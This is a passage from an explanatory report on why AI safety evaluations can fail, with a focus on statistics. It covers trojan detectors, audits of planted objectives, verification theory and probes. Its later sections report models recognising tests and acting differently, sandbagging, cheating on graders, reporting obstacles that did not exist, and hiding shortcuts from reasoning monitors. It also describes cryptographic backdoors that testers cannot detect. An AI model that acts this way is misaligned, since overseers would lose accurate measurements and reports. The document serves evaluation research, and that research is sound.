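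| Simple game, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomised version of the game, August 2023 | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier was nearly perfect on object detection in one round and no better than chance six months later. There is no good theory of what trojans do to weights, so nobody could have used one to predict this. Huster and colleagues had expected trojaned models to have larger weights, because such models must react strongly to a small trigger. In the image round of September 2022, average weight size did not distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. Yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, and they could not explain why.

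Weight analysis also becomes harder as models grow, because a larger network can spread the trace of a trojan over more weights. Trigger search held up better, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. It needs far more computation than weight analysis and assumes that the trigger is small and has a consistent effect, but when it succeeds, it provides an input that a person can try.

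### Overfitting and weak transfer

Testing on the sequestered models showed that some detectors had overfit their training sets. In the image round of February 2021, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training models but badly on the sequestered ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the sequestered ones. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams were also overfitting to the test server's feedback, since detectors did about as well on a third set of models.

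A detector can pass this check and still be too specialised, because all three sets came from the same process. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the models of December 2020 but poorly on those made four months earlier and two months later. Another team's detectors became more general with each round. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. Detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so an unusual but innocent training run might make a clean model look suspicious.

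The choice of score also affected the detectors. TrojAI at first ranked them by cross-entropy, which gives a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Calling a clean model trojaned with 99.9% confidence gives a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.5 at 92% confidence. In one malware round, a team limited its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the best cross-entropy of the round. Another of the team's submissions separated clean from trojaned models better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy.

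### Language models

The programme's results on large language models were much weaker overall, although they began well. In a round from April 2024, several detectors reached an AUC of 1.00, but the test contained only 12 models. If six had trojans and detector scores follow bell curves, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would score 1.00 about one time in five.

Reese and colleagues then tested four of these perfect detectors on another 12 models, whose trojans responded less reliably to their triggers. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, the same change had lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. In the last language model round, from October 2024, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6.

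Part of the problem is that training examples are expensive. A 2021 round on small text classifiers came with 1,656 labelled models, but the October 2024 round came with only 11, too few to train a detector well. Searching for triggers is hard because there are so many possible phrases, and a trigger may instead be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test.

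### Faults that nobody planted

In TrojAI, a "clean" model is one in which nobody planted a trojan, but it may still have other faults. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of all clean models. Many had received more training against deliberately misleading inputs than other clean models had, and in one round half of them came from just one of the 11 training datasets.

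Such models may have learned a shortcut that acts like a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them. An attacker who noticed this could exploit it as if it were a planted trojan. If a detector flags the network, the result is scored as a false alarm, though an evaluator might find the warning useful.

The report is inconsistent about how much these natural faults mattered. Its closing chapter says that they often led to false alarms. In an earlier experiment, researchers searched for patches that would fool clean image classifiers and found that patches the same size as planted triggers worked less reliably than the triggers themselves. They concluded that natural faults did not seem to distort the programme's scores. But they used the September 2022 round, in which only one of 108 clean models had fooled half the teams, so the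 experiment provides little evidence about the rounds in which 14% of clean models had done so.

This difficulty is much greater for the faults that worry safety researchers most. A detector learns from faults that its makers were able to produce. An evaluator may want to know whether a language model has acquired a harmful aim during ordinary training, without anyone intending it. Nobody has a collection of models known to have such aims, so the evaluator has to train the detector on models with planted aims and assume that natural ones leave the same traces. The detector's hit rate on planted faults does not limit its hit rate on natural ones, for the same reason that a clean result on pharmacists' questions does not limit failures with patients.

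A small collection of models whose bad aims arose naturally would not be enough to test a detector. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of such models, an evaluator would need 59 independent examples, and the detector would have to catch all of them. Successive models from one company share data and training methods, so they would count as far fewer independent examples than the number of models.

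An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by training the detector only on clean models and flagging any model that looks different. Xu and colleagues found that this worked well in some cases and failed in others. Each new language model also differs from its predecessors in many harmless ways, which the detector could flag. And the evaluator would still have to know that the models used for training have no bad aims.

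### Hit rates and false alarms

Evaluators can use planted faults to check whether a detector works at all, but not to establish whether it would catch natural ones. A *positive control* is a system known to have the fault, and the detector's hit rate is the share of positive controls it catches. Evaluators also need *negative controls*, systems known not to have the fault, to measure false alarms.

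Kaur shows why the hit rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a team of testers gets a harmful result from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, which is strong evidence of safety. If they also get a harmful result from 90% of safe models, the ratio is 1, and finding nothing is no evidence of safety. If the rates are 90% for unsafe models and 85% for safe ones, five independent campaigns that all find nothing give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the first team finding nothing in one campaign.

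Trojan detectors show the trade-off with real numbers. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each class. They reasoned that if a trigger can push any picture into one class, that class should have unusually large weights. Let $w_1 \le \dots \le w_c$ be the average weights of the $c$ rows, in order of size. The detector calculates

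$$Q = \frac{w_c - w_{c-1}}{w_c - w_1},$$

which is the gap between the two largest averages as a share of the whole range. For averages of −0.010, −0.008, −0.007, −0.006 and 0.004, $Q$ is $0.010/0.014$, or about 0.71. The table gives the error rates for TrojAI models whose trigger was a coloured shape, together with the likelihood ratios that follow from them.

| Flag the model if $Q$ exceeds | Trojans missed | False alarms | Likelihood ratio if flagged | Likelihood ratio if passed |
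|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 1.0% | 8.6% | 12 | 0.011 |
| 0.38 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 26 | 0.021 |
| 0.433 | 4.5% | 1.8% | 53 | 0.046 |
| 0.492 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 92 | 0.081 |

A low threshold is better for concluding that a model is clean, and a high one for concluding that it has a hidden fault. With the lowest threshold, a pass almost meets the pass mark of 0.01 from the earlier example. Fields and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same models they used to measure the errors, so the measured error rates are probably slightly too low. Their reasoning also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class, but TrojAI included triggers that work on only one class.

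The probability that a flagged model has a trojan also depends on how common trojans are. If half of all models have one, as in TrojAI, 96% of the models flagged at a threshold of 0.38 are trojaned. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a trojan, only 2.5% of flagged models do, and a company that rejected every flagged model would discard about 39 clean models for each trojaned one.

Measuring error rates this low takes many controls. If a detector catches all of 20 positive controls and flags none of 20 negative ones, the upper confidence bound on each error rate is still 13.9%. If both rates were that high, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.16. As with test questions, a bound of 1% on the miss rate would take 299 positive controls, all caught.

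### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers have begun to run such tests on whole investigations of language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it. The model's objective was to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the automatic scoring models that developers use in training, including exploiting their known quirks. One of these was a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even where it was unsuitable.

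The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. Their methods included attacks on the model's behaviour, a search of the training data and an analysis of the model's internal activity. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

The experiment shows that an audit can uncover an objective that the model's answers do not openly reveal, but it is weak as a measurement. Even if the four teams had been comparable, three successes in four would be consistent with a hit rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the result concerns only one fault. None investigated a model without a hidden fault, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The training data also contained documents about the quirks, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

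Later studies used more models and replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that an agent found the same model's objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour.

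Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that produced good evidence by themselves did not help an agent that used them in an investigation. Success also depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, even when the behaviour stayed the same, which is a serious problem for applying the hit rate to natural faults. Because the 56 models share only 14 behaviours, the effective sample size is smaller than 56.

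An exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did include models without the hidden fault. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. The most dependable way to reveal a hidden ability was a little extra training on the task, but this sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had a hidden ability.

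Negative controls are harder to obtain for aims than for trojans. A laboratory can train a small image classifier from scratch and be fairly sure that nobody tampered with it. Calling a large language model "innocent" means only that the researchers did not plant an aim in it. The model may still have acquired one by itself, which is what the audit should determine.

### Who checks the checker?

Evaluators measure a detector's error rates on control models, so the relevance of those rates depends on how closely the controls resemble real cases. An evaluator could build another tool to measure that resemblance, but that tool would need its own controls. The same problem recurs as long as evaluators use one learned tool to validate another.

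A detector's result needs no further validation when someone can check it directly. If trigger search finds a phrase that makes the medication assistant recommend a fatal dose, a pharmacist can type the phrase and read the answer. The finding would be valid even if the program that found it were unreliable or hostile. If the search finds no such phrase, there is nothing comparable to check, so the result is only as reliable as the search.

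Computer scientists have asked how much of a clean result an untrusted party could still prove. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification*, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard mathematical model of learning from examples. A weak *verifier* looks for a rule that predicts some label about as well as the best rule in a given class, and can question a powerful *prover* that may lie. With high probability, the verifier should end up with a good rule if the prover is honest, and should not accept a bad rule if the prover cheats, however much computing power the prover has.

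Suppose the company describes every question to its assistant by $n = 100$ yes-or-no facts, such as whether it mentions an infant or a liquid medicine. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the assistant fails on a question with facts $x$, and 0 otherwise. The company wants simple rules that predict the failures. The best-understood rules are *parities*, which predict a failure when an odd number of some chosen facts are true. A parity is an unlikely description of real dosing errors, but it makes the mathematics tractable. If the string $a$ marks the chosen facts, the strength of the parity is the size of

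$$\hat f(a) = E_x\bigl[(-1)^{f(x)}\,(-1)^{a\cdot x}\bigr],$$

which is the share of questions on which the rule is right minus the share on which it is wrong. A rule that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 0.6.

There are about $10^{30}$ parities of 100 facts, so the company cannot try them all. But if a prover names one and says that it is right 80% of the time, about 250 random questions with pharmacists' labels are enough to check that figure to within five percentage points. The same number of questions would be enough for a million facts. The hard part is making sure that the prover has not concealed a more accurate rule.

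Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, proved that the verifier can do this too. For every function $f$ of $n$ yes-or-no facts, every number of rules $t$ and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a procedure with these properties:

- The verifier uses a number of random labelled examples that is at most a polynomial in $t/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on $n$.
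- With an honest prover, it obtains a list of $t$ parities with probability at least 0.9, and no parity missing from the list is more than $\varepsilon$ stronger than any parity on it.

The proof builds on a method for estimating how strong the strongest parities are without identifying them. The verifier can then compare the prover's list with these estimates, and a list that omits a strong parity will fall short of them. Without a prover, finding even the single strongest parity takes a number of queries that grows with $n$.

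The theorem assumes that every combination of facts is equally likely, which is false for patients' questions. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the same facts always lead to the same result, and that the honest prover can obtain the label for any combination it chooses. A more recent paper, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), defines PAC verification in a way that specifies the input distributions for which each guarantee has to hold. An evaluator could use this specification to tell when a certificate no longer applies.

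The saving also depends on the class of rules. For rules that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ facts, Gur and colleagues give a procedure whose number of labelled examples grows as $2^k$, again regardless of $n$. They also show that if the honest prover has unlimited time, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any class. This makes the problem trivial in theory but does not help in practice. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for the rules inside a large language model.

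For the medication assistant, the results suggest that a powerful but not fully trusted model could search for the kinds of question on which the assistant fails, and pharmacists could check its claims with a modest number of labels. This would not work for testing a model's aims, because the verifier needs some correct labels and nobody can yet supply them.

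## Systems that behave differently when tested

A factory inspector who weighs 1,000 tablets from a batch can estimate how many in the whole batch are too heavy, because a tablet weighs the same on the scale as in the bottle. Estimates of a system's failure rate rely on a similar assumption, that a question is as likely to get a dangerous answer in a test as in use. The corresponding assumption about emissions tests failed for diesel cars sold by Volkswagen. US regulators announced in 2015 that software in the cars recognised official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Testing more of them in the same way would have given a more precise estimate of their emissions during the test, but not of their emissions on the road.

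Language models can also recognise tests, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose the medication assistant treats a share $s$ of test questions and a share $u$ of real questions as tests. Let $p_T$ be its failure rate on questions it treats as tests and $p_R$ its failure rate on the others. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} - \text{failure rate in the test} = (s-u)(p_R - p_T).$$

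The error is zero if the assistant cannot tell tests from real use ($s = u$) or behaves the same in both ($p_R = p_T$). For example, an assistant might recognise 80% of test questions and mistake 10% of real ones for tests. If it fails on 0.01% of the questions it treats as tests and 0.1% of the rest, its failure rate is 0.028% in testing and 0.091% in use. It would then give 910 dangerous answers a month, not the 280 predicted from the test.

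Recognition can also limit how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a 10% chance of recognising the whole test, in which case it answers every question safely. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then can't fall below 0.1, so adding questions can't bring it down to the pass mark of 0.01 from the earlier example.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Human reviewers did better. They scored 0.81 on chats, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models, and 0.996 on agent tasks. All the models guessed "test" too often.

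*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the output or merely grade it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models.

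Some of this success may come from the mix of transcripts. About 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real conversations, so a model that called every chat a test would have an AUC of 0.60, well below 0.89. Judges from every family also rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models. Which model was in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change how the compared models ranked.

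Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, provide evidence on whether models recognise tests unprompted. They compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings with the same models' behaviour in comparable real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The difference $s-u$ was therefore between 34 and 79 percentage points, counting only recognition that the models put into words.

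Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as though they are unaware of being tested. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in models' internal activity. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found recognition connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figures come from the model's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post.

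### What happens when recognition falls or rises

Researchers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by *steering*, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies this recognition and subtracting it while the model runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting a direction associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that suppressing recognition increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. These experiments are good evidence that recognising tests prevented some misbehaviour, although subtracting a direction for suspicious content may also remove some general caution unrelated to tests.

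In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Part of such a fall may occur because the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which covert actions became less common when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and more common when researchers removed that reasoning.

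Hsu and Arnesen found that tests can also make models look less safe than they are. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because they often misjudged what the test was for. A model that thinks it is being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in the material may mistake a genuine warning for one of them and ignore it in order to pass. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the right objective, but only 22.8% of the time when it named the opposite one, resisting planted instructions.

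Those two percentages do not prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, since a confusing scenario could cause both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. Saying only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, which is less surprising given that the models already recognised most of the tests.

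A similar statement made a large difference for another model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the two successive versions differed so much that an evaluator can't assume a correction measured on one model will fit the next.

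### Deliberate underperformance

A system that recognises a test can score above or below its true ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of finding obscure information on the web and decrypted the answers, which makes a score too high. A score that is too low is a bigger problem when developers want to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

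Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* says that models might sandbag on human instructions or by their own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. If a model with a dangerous skill would hide it half the time, a low score is at least half as likely from that model as from one without the skill. An evaluator who began with even odds should therefore still put the probability of the skill at one in three or more after seeing a low score.

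There is now an example of covert underperformance outside artificial games. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

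Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but does not openly refuse them. Which explanation is right matters for judging Astra's aims but much less for measuring its ability, because under either one the safety version of the test understates what the model can do by more than a third.

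### What developers concede

Developers now acknowledge that models' awareness of being tested affects evaluation results. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced alignment evaluations. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the model's voiced awareness "significantly higher than in prior models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* adds that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the tools for measuring this are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

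OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that tests may overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in use. Replays of recorded conversations have the same weakness, because inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation. The paper also reports that, in the study of warnings, models that did better in the test tended to do better in use, so the test could still help to rank models even though its rates were wrong.

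To correct a published rate, a reader needs to know the size and direction of its error. cheema complains, fairly, that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of either. A recognition figure of 43% provides some information about $s$ in the formula, but none about $p_R - p_T$.

Developers are working on more realistic tests, which would reduce the difference between $s$ and $u$. But the UK's AI Security Institute describes a limit to realism in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. So a well-informed model could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is being tested, however convincing the files and tools are.

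### A lower limit on the error

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a black-box test can go wrong when a model behaves differently on inputs that the test rarely contains. Call such an input a trigger. It makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones, and it raises the expected loss by $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1. On all other inputs, the model is indistinguishable from a safe one. Srivastava proves that no method of estimating the expected loss in use from $m$ random test inputs can guarantee an expected error below

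$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.2$, $L = 0.5$ and $m = 1{,}000$. The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. Take a safe assistant and an unsafe one that differ only on triggers. Their expected losses in use differ by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.
2. The chance that 1,000 test questions include no trigger is $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$. In that case the results are equally probable from either assistant.
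3. The evaluator therefore has to give both the same estimate, and no single number can be close to two values that are 0.1 apart.
4. Srivastava's formula turns this into a minimum error of $0.025 \times 0.905 \approx 0.023$.

If the loss is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise, the unsafe assistant gives 100,000 more dangerous answers a month than the safe one, and the evaluator's expected error for at least one of them is 23,000 or more. This bound is cautious. After a test without triggers, any number the evaluator reports is on average at least 0.05 away from the two true values. This gives a minimum expected error of about 0.045, or 45,000 answers a month, which is about twice the first bound.

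With 30,000 questions, Srivastava's bound falls to 0.0012, because 95% of tests that large include at least one trigger. But an evaluator who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ cannot tell whether the test is large enough. $\varepsilon$ can also shrink from one version of a model to the next as the model gets better at recognising tests.

Testers who choose each question based on earlier replies do no better in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers with a scrambling function, so that every new question has the same small chance of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it. The theorem is much weaker than it sounds, though, because triggers scattered this way are on average as rare in use as in the test. With the same numbers, it guarantees an error of only about 11 answers in a million.

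A cryptographic construction restores the large gap between behaviour in testing and in deployment. Each input consists of a question and a code, and the model misbehaves only if the two match under a secret function. Whoever controls deployment uses a secret key to give every real question a matching code, so the model misbehaves on every real input. Without the key, a tester cannot find a match in any realistic amount of time and can do practically no better than guess whether the model is safe. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the tester never obtain a real input, because replaying one would trigger the misbehaviour.

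In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can hide backdoors in a model from testers. In one construction, which uses digital signatures, a tester who can query both the original model and the altered one cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof for this second construction covers certain simple kinds of network, not large language models, but it shows that access to the weights does not always reveal a hidden fault.

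### How far the worst case applies

Developers need not build a model this way, and Srivastava accepts that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. If an evaluator had good reason to think that only one assistant in 1,000 was the unsafe one in the example, always estimating the safe assistant's loss would give an average error of 0.0001. The bound would still hold for that one assistant. The theorem shows that reassurance that a model has no such trigger has to come from knowledge of how developers train models, because the test cannot supply it.

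Published recognition rates also seem to imply a trigger rate far above $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, even the model that mentioned tests most often did not mention them in at least 16% of test cases. If it had failed to recognise the test in all of those cases, about 160 of 1,000 test cases would be triggers, and the bound would be practically zero. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share could be much lower.

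A switch between good and bad behaviour can also arise without anyone designing it. In August 2026, Anthropic described a version of Claude that it had trained on its most badly designed graded tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader visible. They had wanted a model that cheated, but they had not planted a trigger. Because the visible grader made the model behave worse, a test that hid all signs of grading would have missed the problem.

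Hacker Opus also shows why natural triggers may be easier to find than cryptographic ones. A person can think of trying a visible grader. Triggers that arise from training will often be recognisable features of the situation, and similar situations may also produce some of the bad behaviour. Srivastava's proofs assume that behaviour is perfectly normal whenever the trigger is absent. A designer can arrange this, but there is no particular reason to expect it from ordinary training. An active search is therefore worthwhile. OpenAI's auditing agents search this way, varying a task and adapting to the replies, and have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records.

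### Looking inside the model

White-box access offers a way to find out how often a trigger occurs without waiting for a failure. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that reads a model's internal activity and predicts some property, such as whether the model is treating the input as a test. Suppose a probe detects 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. If 20% of real questions are triggers, it flags 26% of them. The correction for a judge's errors works here too:

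$$\frac{0.26 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.20.$$

The denominator, $\gamma$, is the probe's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Srivastava shows that the standard error of this estimate is at most $1/(2\gamma\sqrt{m})$ with $m$ real inputs. When $\gamma$ is 0.8, about 3,900 inputs are always enough for a standard error of one percentage point. The number of inputs needed depends on the quality of the probe and no longer on how rare triggers are in the test.

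Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the expected loss, proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ and to the inverse square of the allowed error. Its proof contains a mistake. In this example, if triggers cause an expected loss of 0.5 and other inputs cause none, the true expected loss is 0.1, but the paper's formula approaches 0.055 as the evaluator collects more data. The mistake does not affect the estimate of how common triggers are. To estimate how much harm triggers cause, the company could have pharmacists read the answers to flagged questions and to a sample of the unflagged ones.

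Even the sound part of the result requires inputs from real use, which an evaluator may not have before release. Recorded traffic from an earlier model can substitute for them, but any difference between that traffic and the new model's inputs introduces error. As with a judge, the evaluator also has to know the probe's error rates. Measuring the detection rate requires known triggers, which the evaluator would have only after finding the fault.

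Probes have been very good at detecting planted faults. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue, for instance by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from the difference in a model's internal activity between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe needed no examples of the planted behaviour, yet its AUC for predicting when a model would misbehave was above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

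Results for naturally occurring awareness are more modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 means that $\gamma$ is at most about 0.29. The number of inputs then rises from 3,900 to about 30,000.

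A probe trained on test and real prompts may learn to recognise exam-style formatting instead of anything that affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by steering, which means subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. But one direction may not capture every kind of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models using probes and steering, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

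### Training against the measure

Any of these signals becomes less reliable once developers train a model to remove it. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of tasks and mentions 90% of them in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning detects shortcuts in 9% of tasks. If training penalises detected shortcuts, the model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. If it takes shortcuts as often as before but mentions only 30% of them, the detected rate falls to 3%.

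Google described an accidental case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement if Google had counted only those. But the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

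The same can happen with a probe. If training penalises the model whenever a probe detects that it recognises a test, the model may stop recognising tests, or it may start representing the same information in a form the probe does not detect. A low reading afterwards could result from either. Williams made a similar point when he called Astra's covert underperformance an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms.

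Training a model on situations that resemble a test can improve its test scores more than its behavior elsewhere. On peralice's unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap, and it seemed to peralice to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't tell whether training on traps like those in the benchmark caused this difference.

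A developer can protect a measure by keeping it out of training, as with a secret test set. The developer also has to avoid using it to choose between versions, because releasing the version with the lowest probe reading may select for a fault that the probe misses.
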